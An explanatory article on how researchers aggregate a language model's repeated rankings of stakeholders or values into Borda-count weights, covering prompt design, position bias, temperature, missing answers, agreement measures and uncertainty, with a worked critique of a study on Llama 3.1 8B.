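# Turning a language model's repeated rankings into preference weights: the Borda count and its alternatives

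## Rankings, points and weights

The Borda count combines several rankings of the same items into one result. Each item earns points for its place in each ranking, and the item with the largest total comes first. The points fall by the same amount from one place to the next. With four items, first place might earn 4 points, second place 3, third place 2 and last place 1. Academies, student governments and sports leagues have used the rule or variants of it, and Slovenia uses it to elect two members of its National Assembly.

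Researchers now apply the same arithmetic to large language models. They ask a model many times to rank a fixed set of items, such as stakeholders in a company, moral values or candidates for a post. They assign points to each place in the ranking, average each item's points, and treat the averages as the model's default priorities. An organisation seeking a model's advice on cutting costs might want to know beforehand whether it will lean towards shareholders or staff.

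Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, ran a study of this kind on two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. One was the base model, and the other had been trained further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. The prompts described eight business decisions in deliberately generic terms. Each prompt gave one request from each of five stakeholders (shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability) and told the model to rank the five. Park collected 50 valid rankings per decision from each version, 400 per version, and turned them into weights with the Borda count. Shareholders came first in 69% of the base model's rankings. After the further training, shareholders came first in 28% and customers in 42%.

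### Why ask for a ranking

A researcher could avoid converting places to points by having the model rate each stakeholder from 1 to 7. The main objection to ratings comes from survey research on human values, where people approve of nearly all the items. Respondents who rate honesty, security and freedom one at a time tend to put all of them near the top of the scale, so their answers reveal little about which value they would put first when two conflict. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) links this failure to differentiate to items that are uniformly popular or unpopular. A ranking forces respondents to differentiate, because only one item can be first.

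Alwin and Krosnick's *The measurement of values in surveys* notes that ranking has long been the usual way to measure social values, and compares it with rating on data from the 1980 General Social Survey in the United States. The two methods gave a similar order of values in the aggregate, so the case for ranking seems to rest much more on how sharply it separates the items than on any difference in the order.

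Developers train language models to be helpful and inoffensive, which can bias their answers on rating scales towards whatever looks good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) measured this bias in nine models. Each model played 50 invented personas. It rated 60 personality statements on a seven-point scale, and it also judged the same statements in 30 pairs, saying which fitted better and by how much. Each model did both tasks twice, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to make the best possible impression. The instruction to impress moved the ratings in the flattering direction on all five personality traits in every model. All 45 of these shifts were statistically significant, compared with only 4 of 45 when the models judged pairs.

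This supports ranking less strongly than it may appear to, because Okada and colleagues had matched the two statements in each pair for social desirability, so that neither was the obviously nicer answer. The items in a list of stakeholders or values aren't matched this way, so a model can still put the most respectable one first. Okada and colleagues also explain a drawback of comparative answers. If each comparison distributes a fixed total of points, simple totals carry no information about absolute standing, so a model with strong regard for all five stakeholders and a model with hardly any could return identical rankings.

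Other evidence on the choice of format is mixed. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, found that forced choice (any format in which the respondent must pick between options) captured differences between models better than rating scales did. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, finds that earlier studies disagree even about the direction in which forced choice distorts a model's answers. In one study, choices became more random after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, cultural effects grew stronger when the researchers no longer restricted the model to fixed options.

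The response format sometimes makes little difference. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 scenarios, first choosing among three strategies and then rating each from 1 to 5, and the links between personality and strategy stayed largely the same. *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), which compares models for use in online counselling, treats ranking as a tie-breaker. Ratings were generally sufficient except where models scored close together. Two models tied at 73% "Good" ratings, and only their average ranks, 3.21 and 3.46, separated them. Ranking is probably most useful where every item is attractive and the researcher wants to know about trade-offs between them, as is usually the case with lists of stakeholders and values.

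A ranking allows no ties and doesn't show how far apart the items are. The answer looks the same whether a model places customers just ahead of employees or far ahead of them. Any distances in the final weights therefore come from the points the researcher chose and from how the answers vary over many repetitions.

### Why one answer is not enough

To generate text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely candidate. Unless the researcher turns this randomness off, the same question can produce different rankings, and any single ranking is one draw from a distribution the researcher has not yet seen.

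Answers to the same question can vary widely. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (*Ask Again*, 2026) asked the public web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 questions that call for a list, 50 times each for two countries, and collected 60,000 responses. Two answers to the same question named a different first item 32% of the time. Changes in which items were listed explain only part of this, because the first item could differ even between answers with exactly the same items. These products search the web as they answer, so some of the variation may come from the search rather than the model. A ranking task that fixes its four or five items in the prompt removes that source of variation and should produce steadier answers, but how much steadier would need to be measured.

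Detecting any of this requires repeated rankings. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes consistency within one round of judgements from agreement between rounds, and illustrates the difference with a judge that shuffles the candidates at random. Each of that judge's rounds is free of contradictions, but the rounds are unrelated to one another.

For this reason, several groups treat disagreement between answers as data. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asks models to choose between two outcomes, varies the order of the options, and records the probability that a model picks each one. Park drew samples at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, to estimate probabilities instead of relying on one response. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also repeats each comparison, in both orders and under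 several wordings, and argues that a model's choices fit several underlying orderings better than a single one. If that is right, an average over many answers may describe an ordering that the model seldom or never gives.

Averages can be stable even when single answers vary. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) examines models that judge other models' output. Verdicts on individual items changed when the judge ran again, but across ten repetitions the main judge always placed the same models above the baseline and in the top one, top three and top five.

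### The terms

A *run* is one sampled answer from the model, here a complete ranking of the items. A *ranking* is a strict order from first to last, so A-B-C-D puts A first and D last.

A *points scheme* lists the points for first place, second place and so on, with a worse rank never earning more points than a better one. Two examples are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, 0, 0, 0. A *positional rule* is any aggregation rule that adds up points from a points scheme. The Borda count is the positional rule whose points fall by the same amount at each rank. The scheme 1, 0, 0, 0 counts only first places, and dividing that count by the number of runs gives an item's *top-choice share*, which is 69% for shareholders in Park's base model.

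A *weight vector* holds one non-negative number per item, and the numbers sum to one. If the items in the ranking A-B-C-D receive 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, dividing by the total of ten gives the weight vector (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Averaging these vectors over all runs gives a weight vector for the model.

The *model prior* is the set of priorities a model shows when the prompt gives no direction, such as the base model's tendency to put shareholders first under neutral wording. It differs from a Bayesian prior, which is a probability held before seeing the data.

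### Twenty runs and four answers

The choice of rule can matter a lot, as an invented data set shows. A model ranks four items, A, B, C and D, twenty times. It gives the order A-B-C-D nine times, B-C-D-A six times and C-B-D-A five times. The following table shows how often each item lands in each place (own arithmetic).

| Item | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
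| B | 6 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 11 | 9 |

Item A ranks first in 9 runs and last in 11, never in between. B always ranks first or second, and D always ranks third or lower.

Four ways of combining these runs give four different orders (own arithmetic). Three are positional rules: top-choice share, the Borda count, and the points 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, which Nauru uses in its parliamentary elections. The fourth, pairwise majority, compares the items two at a time and puts the one that ranks higher in more runs ahead of the other.

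| Rule | Resulting order | Place of A |
|---|---|---|
| Top-choice share | A-B-C-D | First |
| Points 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | B-A-C-D | Second |
| Borda count | B-C-A-D | Third |
| Pairwise majority | B-C-D-A | Last |

Item A takes every place from first to last on the same data. One researcher could report A as the model's top priority and another as its lowest, without either making an arithmetic error.

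The example is deliberately awkward, and several rules will often give the same order when the runs are less divided. Still, items of this type seem plausible. In Park's base model, shareholders came first in 69% of runs and had an average rank of 1.82. Their average rank in the other 31% was therefore about 3.6 out of 5 (own arithmetic from Park's figures). This is slightly worse than the 3.5 that an even spread over second to fifth place would give, so shareholders showed no tendency to finish close to first place when they missed it.

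### From electing a winner to estimating weights

Ramon Llull described a procedure equivalent to the Borda count in a 1283 novel, for electing an abbess. Nicholas of Cusa unsuccessfully proposed the count itself in the 1430s for electing the Holy Roman Emperor. Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval engineer, devised it again and dated his proposal to 1770, although his paper seems to date from 1784. The French Academy of Sciences used it as its only method for electing members from 1795 to 1800.

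An early complaint about the Borda count was that voters could manipulate the result by putting a strong rival at the bottom of their lists. Borda replied that he had meant his scheme for honest men. The problem matters little when the ballots are independent runs of a model, since no run has access to the others. Condorcet, a contemporary of Borda's, complained that the result depends on irrelevant factors, because adding or removing a minor candidate can change who wins. That complaint applies to a list of stakeholders as much as to a list of politicians.

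Condorcet also helped to change how people understood the purpose of such counts. He treated an election as a way to pool imperfect estimates of each candidate's merit, and Laplace later gave a probabilistic justification for Borda's evenly spaced points. On that view, the totals might measure merit as well as decide the winner.

Work on language models uses Borda scores both to choose a winner and as quantities. In *Lark* (2025), simulated stakeholders rank candidate strategies, and the system adopts the one with the highest Borda total. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues that the standard way of training models on human comparisons between answers effectively implements Borda scoring. Park's study uses the averaged points as quantities and does not choose a winner.

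In an election, only the order of the candidates matters, and Borda noted that the number of points for last place does not affect it if every voter ranks every candidate. In a weight vector, the sizes of the weights matter too, and the points for last place do affect those. With points of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the ranking A-B-C-D gives A a weight of 0.4 and D a weight of 0.1. With 3, 2, 1 and 0, the order is the same, but A's weight rises to 0.5 and D's falls to zero (own arithmetic).

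Park's main conclusion about stakeholders depends on the sizes of the weights. Park measures imbalance by adding up the absolute differences between the model's weights and equal weights, and gets about 0.316 for the base model and 0.300 for the version with further training. From these figures Park concludes that the training changed which stakeholders the model favoured without bringing it much closer to balance. The order of the five stakeholders alone could not support that claim, and a different points scheme would have produced different figures from the same 800 rankings.

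## Collecting the rankings and deciding how many are needed

### Wording the request

The wording of the prompt determines what the ranking means. In *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) asked models to rank six themes by "their importance to your optimal functioning as an LLM", using each number from 1 (most important) to 6 (least important) once. Stating the direction of the scale prevents a model from treating 6 as best and returning a reversed ranking that still looks valid. The prompt also defined the themes. For example, it defined Relational Integration as building trust and interacting constructively with users, and Agency as setting and pursuing goals independently.

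Models can mention two themes equally often and still rank one much lower than the other. Lau and colleagues first gave 11 models five open-ended prompts about optimal functioning and sorted 547 points from the answers into the six themes. Social Good and Relational Integration each made up 6.58% of the points. In the ranking task, 11 models from largely the same developers gave Social Good a mean rank of 2.09 and Relational Integration 4.48. Agency came up only nine times in the open-ended answers, almost always when the prompt took the viewpoint of an autonomous system or asked about an AI's flourishing. A ranking therefore describes the answer to one question in one wording, so a broader claim about priorities needs several wordings.

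A prompt meant to measure a model's prior should not hint at the answer the user wants. For decisions with two options, Park defines the baseline by a neutral framing that leaves both options defensible, and contrasts it with framings such as a crisis or competitive pressure. Neutrality is harder with five items. If shareholders make a specific request with a figure and communities make a vague one, the ranking may reflect the quality of the requests. Descriptions of similar length and detail help, as do several neutral paraphrases.

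### Shuffling the items

The order in which a prompt lists the items can affect the model's ranking. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, isolated this effect in three small models that ranked 25 films or books for a user. They read each ranking from the model's probabilities instead of sampling text, so the same prompt always produced the same ranking. They then shuffled the list 20 times and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Mean tau was between 0.58 and 0.70, so rankings from two shuffles of the same list disagreed on 15% to 21% of the pairs on average (own arithmetic).

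The direction of the effect varies between studies. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models Bito and colleagues tested, favoured films late in the list. *Ranked by Position* (2026) moved a single item through every position while the rest of the list stayed the same, and found that the item did best in early-middle positions. Its mean output rank differed by 3.09 places between its best and worst positions. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026), which concerns search results, the baseline methods did worse when the relevant passage came late. No fixed correction would suit all three cases. The lists in these studies are also much longer than a list of five stakeholders, where the effect could be smaller or different.

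The usual remedy is to shuffle the items before every run. With a fixed order, the position effect is the same each time, so 500 runs only give a more precise estimate of a biased ranking. Shuffling puts each item in both good and bad positions, so most of the effect cancels out in the average and the rest appears as extra variation between runs. Bito and colleagues found that combining three shuffles with the Borda count raised mean tau to between 0.72 and 0.80.

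Five items can be listed in 120 different orders. Rotating the list needs fewer runs: five runs put each item in each position once, although each item mostly keeps the same neighbours. *Hearing the Order* (2025), a study of audio models answering multiple-choice questions, found that using every order gave more reliable results than rotation. With 50 runs, a reasonable compromise is ten full cycles of rotation, each starting from a new random order.

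Researchers should store the input order with each answer so they can check whether an item's rank depends on its position in the input. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025), an earlier paper by Bito, Ren and He, shuffles the list before every request and averages Kendall's tau over all pairs of answers. If the answers come from sampled text, some of the disagreement will be random, and a second batch of runs with one fixed order shows roughly how much.

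An item's name may also affect its ranking. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models rank one another's answers, and they randomised the order and removed the names of the models that wrote the answers. Names can't be removed from stakeholders or values, because the name is what the model is ranking.

### Temperature and reading the answer

Temperature can change the average ranking as well as how much the answers vary. In the twenty-run example, the three rankings begin with different items, so the first item determines the rest of the ranking. Suppose the model's probabilities of starting with A, B and C match the observed 45%, 30% and 25%. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, giving 57%, 25% and 18%. A's mean rank then improves from 2.65 to 2.29, while C's worsens from 2.20 to 2.39, so A now ranks ahead of C. At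 a temperature of zero, the model would answer A-B-C-D every time (own arithmetic).

A temperature of 1.0 is the natural choice for describing the model's own distribution of answers. A study of a deployed product should use the product's temperature. Comparisons between models should use the same temperature for every model, since a lower temperature makes almost any model look more consistent.

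A program then has to turn the text into a ranking. It should accept an answer as complete only if every item appears exactly once, and keep the raw text of everything it rejects. Bito and colleagues avoided parsing failures by reading the rankings from probabilities, but this requires access to those probabilities.

### Refusals, ties and short lists

Some runs will not produce a complete ranking. The model may refuse, tie two items or stop partway through the list. Suppose that in the nine A-B-C-D runs of the twenty-run example, the model names only A, although it would have continued with B, C and D if asked. The other eleven rankings are complete. The table gives the Borda totals under four treatments of the nine short answers, with 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for first to fourth place (own arithmetic).

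| Treatment of the nine short answers | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (complete rankings) | 47 | 66 | 56 | 31 | B-C-A-D |
| Zero points for unranked items | 47 | 39 | 38 | 22 | A-B-C-D |
| Averaged places for unranked items | 47 | 57 | 56 | 40 | B-C-A-D |
| Emerson's rule | 20 | 39 | 38 | 22 | B-C-D-A |
| Discard the answer | 11 | 39 | 38 | 22 | B-C-D-A |

Discarding the short answers puts A last, because the model cut its answer short in exactly the runs that favoured A. Discarding is safe only if whether an answer is cut short is unrelated to the ranking the model would have given. If unranked items get zero points instead, A comes first, because it keeps its full score in the nine short runs while B, C and D lose all the points they would have received.

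Averaging treats the missing items as tied for the remaining places. B, C and D share the remaining 3, 2 and 1 points, so each gets 2. This restores the original order here, although B's lead over C shrinks from ten points to one. The method assumes that the model would have ranked every item it named above every item it left out, which is plausible when an answer is cut off.

Peter Emerson, in *The original Borda count and partial voting* (2013), defends a different rule, which he attributes to Borda. If a voter ranks only some of the candidates, the last one ranked gets 1 point, the one above it gets 2, and so on, while unranked candidates get none. A ballot naming only A therefore gives A only 1 point, which encourages voters to complete their ballots. That incentive has no effect on a model's runs, so here the rule mostly penalises items that happen to come first in short answers. Dividing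 each run's points by their total removes this penalty, because a list containing only A then gives A a weight of 1. The zero-point treatment also gives A a weight of 1, while averaging gives it 0.4 (own arithmetic).

Averaging also handles explicit ties. If two of four items tie for second place, each gets a rank of 2.5 and earns 2.5 points, so the run still distributes ten points. Giving both 3 points would raise the total to 11 and favour tied items. Breaking ties by the order in which the model wrote the items may reintroduce the influence of input order. Many prompts, including the one Lau and colleagues used, forbid ties. A model with no preference between two items then has to put one first, and shuffling should make the resulting errors roughly cancel.

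A refusal contains no ranking to average, but it limits how precise the result can be. If 25 requests produced the twenty rankings and five refusals, A's top-choice share is 45% of the valid runs. Its share of all 25 could be anywhere from 36% to 56%, depending on how the model would have ranked the options in the runs it refused (own arithmetic). Refusals may also cluster in the scenarios with the sharpest conflicts. A quota of valid rankings, such as Park's 50 per decision, could take far more attempts with one model than with another, so the number of rejected answers should appear beside the results, by model and by scenario.

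### Measuring agreement with Kendall's W

Kendall's W summarises how far a set of complete rankings agree. Take m runs of n items and add up each item's ranks over the runs. The average of these rank sums is m(n + 1)/2. Let S be the sum of the squared differences between the rank sums and that average. Then

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

W is 1 when all runs give the same ranking and 0 when all items have the same rank sum. Tied ranks need a small correction to the formula.

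In the twenty-run example, the rank sums of A, B, C and D are 53, 34, 44 and 69, and their average is 50. The differences from that average are 3, −16, −6 and 19, and S, the sum of their squares, is 662. With m = 20 and n = 4, W is 7,944 divided by 24,000, or about 0.33 (own arithmetic).

A low W can come from consistent groups of runs that disagree with each other, as well as from noise. W is 0.33 in the twenty-run example, but the nine A-B-C-D runs agree perfectly and the other eleven have a W of 0.90 among themselves (own arithmetic). A model that gave one order half the time and its reverse the other half would score 0, as would a model that ranked each item equally often in each place. Researchers should therefore look at the most frequent rankings as well as W. Statistical significance adds little, because the standard test only checks whether the runs agree more than random orderings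 would. The twenty-run example passes it with p below 0.001 (own arithmetic).

Lau and colleagues report much higher agreement. Each of their 11 models ranked the six themes 20 times. W within a model ranged from 0.66 for WizardLM-2 to 0.98 for DeepSeek V3, and was above 0.90 for eight of the 11. Agency came last in every run of every model, and the researchers left it out of the comparison between models. On the other five themes, the models broadly agreed with one another (W = 0.72). Ethics and Responsibility had the best mean rank (1.51), followed by Social Good (2.09), Performance (2.65), Adaptive Capacity (4.27) and Relational Integration (4.48).

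One item that always comes last is enough to raise W. If a model put Agency sixth every time and ordered the other five at random, W would be about 0.43 over many runs (own arithmetic), so the baseline for a W that includes Agency is 0.43 rather than zero.

The order in which the prompt listed the themes could also have contributed to the agreement. Lau and colleagues describe a single prompt repeated 20 times and don't mention shuffling the themes. Their table of definitions lists the themes in the same order as the models' average ranking, except that Ethics and Responsibility comes third instead of first. If the prompt used the table's order, some of the agreement may reflect position. But position probably doesn't explain the whole result, because a later questionnaire listed the themes in a different order and their average ratings still followed the same order as the rankings.

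That questionnaire covered 75 models, whereas the W figures describe only the 11 models in the ranking task. Each model rated 12 statements, two per theme, from 0 to 10, and did so ten times. A group of 376 people in the United States rated the same statements. Lau and colleagues scored each model on how closely its profile matched the average human profile, combining the correlation between the two with the size of the gaps. Scores ranged from 0.116 to 0.575, and 56 of the 75 models scored above the median person's 0.317. Lau and colleagues caution against reading this as superior alignment, since models give more regular answers than individuals do and so sit closer to an average.

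The models with low scores mostly exaggerated the gaps between themes, and Lau and colleagues conclude that most models reproduced the human ordering. Nearly all of that match seems to come from Agency, which both models and people rated far below the other themes (1.79 and 3.55). Among the other five themes, Kendall's tau between the models' average ratings and the human averages is zero (calculated here from the published means). People rated Adaptive Capacity highest of the five, and the models rated it fourth. The human averages for these themes are close together, so their order may be partly noise, but a correlation of zero gives little support to the claim that models and people share an ordering.

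High agreement between runs also doesn't show that a model's judgements are coherent. Pokharel and colleagues had three small models compare people two at a time for housing or emergency care, at a temperature of 0.1. Qwen2.5-7B gave the most similar rankings across runs on all four data sets, but on three of them its choices within a run formed cycles more often than the other models' did, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A complete ranking can't contain such a cycle, so asking for one hides this kind of inconsistency.

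### Standard errors and the bootstrap

Suppose a model is equally likely to put an item in any of five places. The mean rank is 3, and the squared distances from it are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2, so the standard deviation is √2, or 1.41. The standard error of a mean rank is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. With 50 runs, it is 1.41/√50, or 0.20, and a 95% interval extends about 0.4 of a place on either side of the mean. Halving the width of that interval takes 200 runs.

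A model with divided preferences needs more runs than an indifferent one. If it ranks shareholders first in half the runs and last in the other half, the standard deviation rises to 2 and the standard error to 0.28 (own arithmetic). The formula also assumes that runs are independent, so each request should start a new conversation.

Most findings concern the gap between two items, whose ranks are not independent because items in the same run compete for places. The safest method is to take the difference between their ranks in each run and calculate the standard error of the mean difference. With five items in random order and 50 runs, this standard error is 0.32. It would take about 320 runs for a gap of a quarter of a place to equal two standard errors. In the twenty-run example, C's mean rank is better than A's by 0.45, with a standard error of 0.50, so it is unclear which of the two should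 be second in the Borda count (own arithmetic).

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by resampling. The researcher draws 20 rankings at random from the 20 collected, putting each one back before the next draw, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. They then recalculate the result, and repeat the whole procedure several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results forms an interval. Each draw must take a whole ranking, because the ranks within a run depend on one another. In the twenty-run example, A would overtake C in somewhat under a fifth of the resamples (own arithmetic, using a normal approximation).

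This method works for any quantity computed from the rankings, even one with no simple formula, such as the imbalance or the order under a particular points scheme. It cannot correct a bias that all the runs share, such as one caused by a fixed input order. Bito and colleagues use the word "bootstrapping" for a different procedure, averaging over three shuffles.

### Runs from several scenarios

Resampling individual runs can badly understate the uncertainty when the runs come from only a few scenarios. Suppose there are eight business decisions with 50 runs each, ranks vary within a decision with a standard deviation of 1.41, and the true mean rank varies between decisions with a standard deviation of 0.5. Treating the 400 rankings as one pool gives a standard error of about 0.08. If the eight decisions are meant to represent business decisions in general, the correct standard error is about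 0.19. Ten times as many runs per decision would lower it only to 0.18, but spreading the original 400 runs over 32 decisions would lower it to 0.11 (own arithmetic).

A bootstrap for a general claim should therefore resample decisions. The researcher draws eight with replacement and takes all the runs from each one drawn. To compare two models on the same decisions, they keep both models' runs for each decision together. With only eight decisions, the resulting interval is rough and tends to be too narrow. For a claim about only those eight decisions, resampling runs within each decision is enough.

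The number of repeats needed in each context depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study people who vote between two language models on different tasks. They want to rank the models by average utility, and they assume that the chance of preferring a model rises along an S-shaped curve as its utility advantage grows. One comparison per context, meaning one person on one task, can be too few, however many people take part. Suppose model X wins 75% of the time in 70% of contexts and 2% of the time in the rest. It wins 53% of all comparisons, yet its average utility is lower, because its disadvantage in the second group of contexts is much larger than its advantage in the first (own arithmetic).

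Repeated comparisons in the same context help reveal these differences. Let Δ be the smallest gap in average utility between any two models. Aiyer and Shao show that simply averaging the estimates from each context needs a number of repeats that grows at least as fast as 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples the number needed. Better methods need only on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats, so halving the gap adds a roughly constant number. No method can improve on that growth rate. One of their algorithms varies the number of repeats at random, and it averaged between 1 and 2.24 repeats in simulations.

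Mean ranks and average Borda points are easier to estimate. Each run produces a value that the researcher can average directly, so one run in each of many randomly chosen scenarios gives an unbiased estimate. In the example above, 400 decisions with a single run each would have a standard error of about 0.08, even for a claim about decisions in general (own arithmetic). The researcher would need at least two runs in some scenarios to separate differences between scenarios from randomness within them. Beyond that, adding scenarios usually improves the estimate more than adding repeats, provided the researcher can write enough realistic scenarios.

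## Turning the rankings into Borda weights

### From ranks to weights

The conversion begins with a single run. If there are S items, the item at rank k earns S − k + 1 points, so first place earns S points and last place earns 1. The points in a complete ranking add up to S(S + 1)/2, which is 10 for four items and 15 for five. Dividing each item's points by this total gives its weight:

weight at rank k = (S − k + 1) / (S(S + 1)/2).

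With five items, the weights from first place to last are 0.333, 0.267, 0.200, 0.133 and 0.067. The researcher then averages each item's weights over all the runs.

In the twenty-run example, item A ranks first nine times (weight 0.4) and last eleven times (weight 0.1), so its average weight is (9 × 0.4 + 11 × 0.1)/20 = 0.235. The same calculation gives 0.330 for B, 0.280 for C and 0.155 for D (own arithmetic). Adding up all the points and dividing once at the end gives the same weights as long as every run ranks every item, because the points in each run then have the same total.

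### The weight is the mean rank on another scale

Because the points fall by the same amount at each rank, an item's average points depend only on its average rank. If r is the item's mean rank over all runs, then

mean weight = (S + 1 − r) / (S(S + 1)/2).

A's mean rank is 2.65, and (5 − 2.65)/10 is again 0.235. *Globally Homogenous Mixture Components and Local Heterogeneity of Rank Data* (2016) expresses the same relationship with two scores. An item's Borda score is the number of items ranked below it, and its reverse Borda score is the number ranked above it. The two scores add up to one less than the total number of items, so the average of one determines the average of the other.

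A Borda weight therefore contains no information beyond the mean rank, so a study that reports both is reporting the same result twice. With five items, a difference of one place in mean rank changes the weight by 0.067. Standard errors convert in the same way, so the standard error of 0.20 places for an indifferent model after 50 runs becomes 0.013 in weight (own arithmetic). Two items with the same mean rank get the same weight however their ranks are spread. For example, an item that always comes third out of five and an item that comes first in half the runs and last in the other half both get 0.200.

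The formula is useful for checking published results. Park reports a mean rank of 1.82 for shareholders in the base model. The formula gives a weight of (6 − 1.82)/15, or 0.279, which matches the weight Park reports.

### Park's stakeholder experiment

Park, of the Bank for International Settlements, studies what an organisation takes on when it adopts a commercial model for decision support. A vendor's training limits the recommendations the model will realistically produce, and Park calls the remaining range the behavioural feasible set. In one experiment, Park gives four models a choice between two options and tests whether pressure in the prompt can reverse their usual answer. The models include OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The ranking experiment covers only the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so its weights don't measure the preferences of the commercial models.

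The eight decisions concern a discretionary budget, cost reduction, dividends, moving a facility, choosing suppliers, automation, integration after an acquisition, and the response to an operational incident. In the cost reduction decision, shareholders ask the firm to cut costs aggressively to improve margins. Employees ask it to avoid layoffs and protect benefits, customers ask it to maintain service quality, and communities ask it to avoid local job losses. The request on behalf of sustainability is to leave sustainability programmes alone.

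Park randomised the order of the stakeholders for each sample, but used the same orders for both versions of the model. When the base model gave an unusable answer, Park replaced it with a new sample. The table below gives the main results. The weights for customers and for the further-trained version were calculated for this report from Park's mean ranks.

| | Base model | After further training |
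|---|---|---|
| Shareholders ranked first | 69% | 28% |
| Shareholders' mean rank | 1.82 | 3.01 |
| Shareholders' weight | 0.279 | 0.199 |
| Customers ranked first | 8% | 42% |
| Customers' mean rank | 2.88 | 1.88 |
| Customers' weight | 0.208 | 0.275 |
| Imbalance | 0.316 | 0.300 |

Most of the change was a shift from shareholders to customers. Shareholders lost 1.19 places on average and customers gained 1.00, so the other three stakeholders gained 0.19 places combined (own arithmetic). Using a bootstrap that resampled individual runs, Park found statistically significant shifts for shareholders, customers and employees. Park also reports that the pattern was consistent across the eight decisions.

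Park concludes from the last row of the table that the training moved the priorities without evening them out. Park describes the base model as leaning towards shareholders and the further-trained version as leaning towards customers and employees. An organisation that hasn't measured the weights can't know which of these leanings it has adopted.

The wording of the decisions may have affected the weights. Park says that the scenarios do not favour any stakeholder, but the cost reduction decision opens by stating that the firm must reduce costs, and the relocation decision gives lower costs as the purpose, so in both the shareholders' request matches the firm's stated aim. In the dividend decision, shareholders want a higher payout, while the other four stakeholders want the firm to reinvest, each in a different area. Both versions of the model received the same prompts, so the wording is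 a bigger problem for the claim that the base model favours shareholders than for the claim that training moved it away from them.

Apart from the first-place shares, Park reports no results, in the main text or the appendices, that score the rankings differently from the Borda count. The mean ranks give the same information as the Borda weights.

### The largest possible imbalance

With five items, equal weights are 0.200 each, and the weights from a single ranking differ from them by 0.133, 0.067, 0, 0.067 and 0.133. The imbalance of one ranking is the sum of these differences, 0.40. Averaging rankings cannot raise this figure, so 0.40 is the maximum for any set of runs (own arithmetic).

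One-based Borda weights for five items must lie between 1/15 and 1/3, so even a model that ranked shareholders first in every run would give them only a third of the total weight. The maximum imbalance is therefore 0.4, compared with 1.6 if one stakeholder could receive all the weight. Park's two figures are 79% and 75% of the Borda maximum (own arithmetic), so they describe models whose rankings lean strongly in one direction, even though an imbalance of 0.316 can look modest.

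Park illustrates the measure with the weights 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, which have an imbalance of 0.30. As Borda weights, they would correspond to mean ranks of 1.5, 2.25, 3, 3.75 and 4.5 (own arithmetic). These mean ranks indicate a clear and fairly stable order, even though the top weight is only three times the bottom one.

Low imbalance does not necessarily indicate balanced judgement. A single complete ranking always has the maximum imbalance of 0.40, because it must put one item first and another last, so the figure can be low only when runs disagree. A model that ranked the stakeholders at random would therefore appear almost perfectly balanced. The full 0.40 could come from a model that gave all five nearly equal weight but always resolved the small differences in the same way.

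Imbalance is therefore closely related to Kendall's W, since both measure how far apart the mean ranks are and tend to rise as the runs agree more. This matters for Park's comparison because further training may have made the model's answers more consistent as well as changing their direction. In Park's experiment with two options, the same training made the model's choices much more one-sided. If something similar happened in the rankings, greater consistency could have kept the imbalance high even if the model's underlying priorities had become more equal. The published figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

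*Lark*, the system in which simulated stakeholders rank candidate strategies, uses a similar measure but appears to interpret it backwards. It divides the standard deviation of the strategies' Borda scores by their mean and treats a low result as a sign of consensus. Suppose three equally influential stakeholders rank three strategies, giving 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last. If they all agree on the order, the strategies average 2, 1 and 0 points, and the measure is 0.82. If they disagree so that each strategy comes first once, second once and last once, every strategy averages 1 point and the measure is zero (own arithmetic).

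### The points for last place

In his 1784 paper, Borda gave last place 1 point, but modern usage usually gives it 0. Under the zero-based version, the item at rank k earns S − k points, and a complete ranking of S items totals S(S − 1)/2. Starting at 0 instead of 1 leaves the order unchanged but spreads the weights further apart, as the table shows for the twenty-run example (own arithmetic).

| | Mean rank | One-based weight | Zero-based weight |
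|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.65 | 0.235 | 0.225 |
| B | 1.70 | 0.330 | 0.383 |
| C | 2.20 | 0.280 | 0.300 |
| D | 3.45 | 0.155 | 0.092 |
| Imbalance | | 0.220 | 0.367 |
| Largest possible imbalance | | 0.400 | 0.667 |
| Imbalance divided by the largest possible | | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A one-based weight is a mixture of a zero-based weight and an equal weight, because every item receives one extra point in each run. These extra points pull the weights closer together. With five items, they make up 5 of the 15 points in each run, so one-based weights are two-thirds zero-based weights and one-third equal weights. Switching to zero-based points removes the equal part and multiplies every imbalance by 1.5. Park's imbalances of 0.316 and 0.300 would become 0.474 and 0.450 (own arithmetic).

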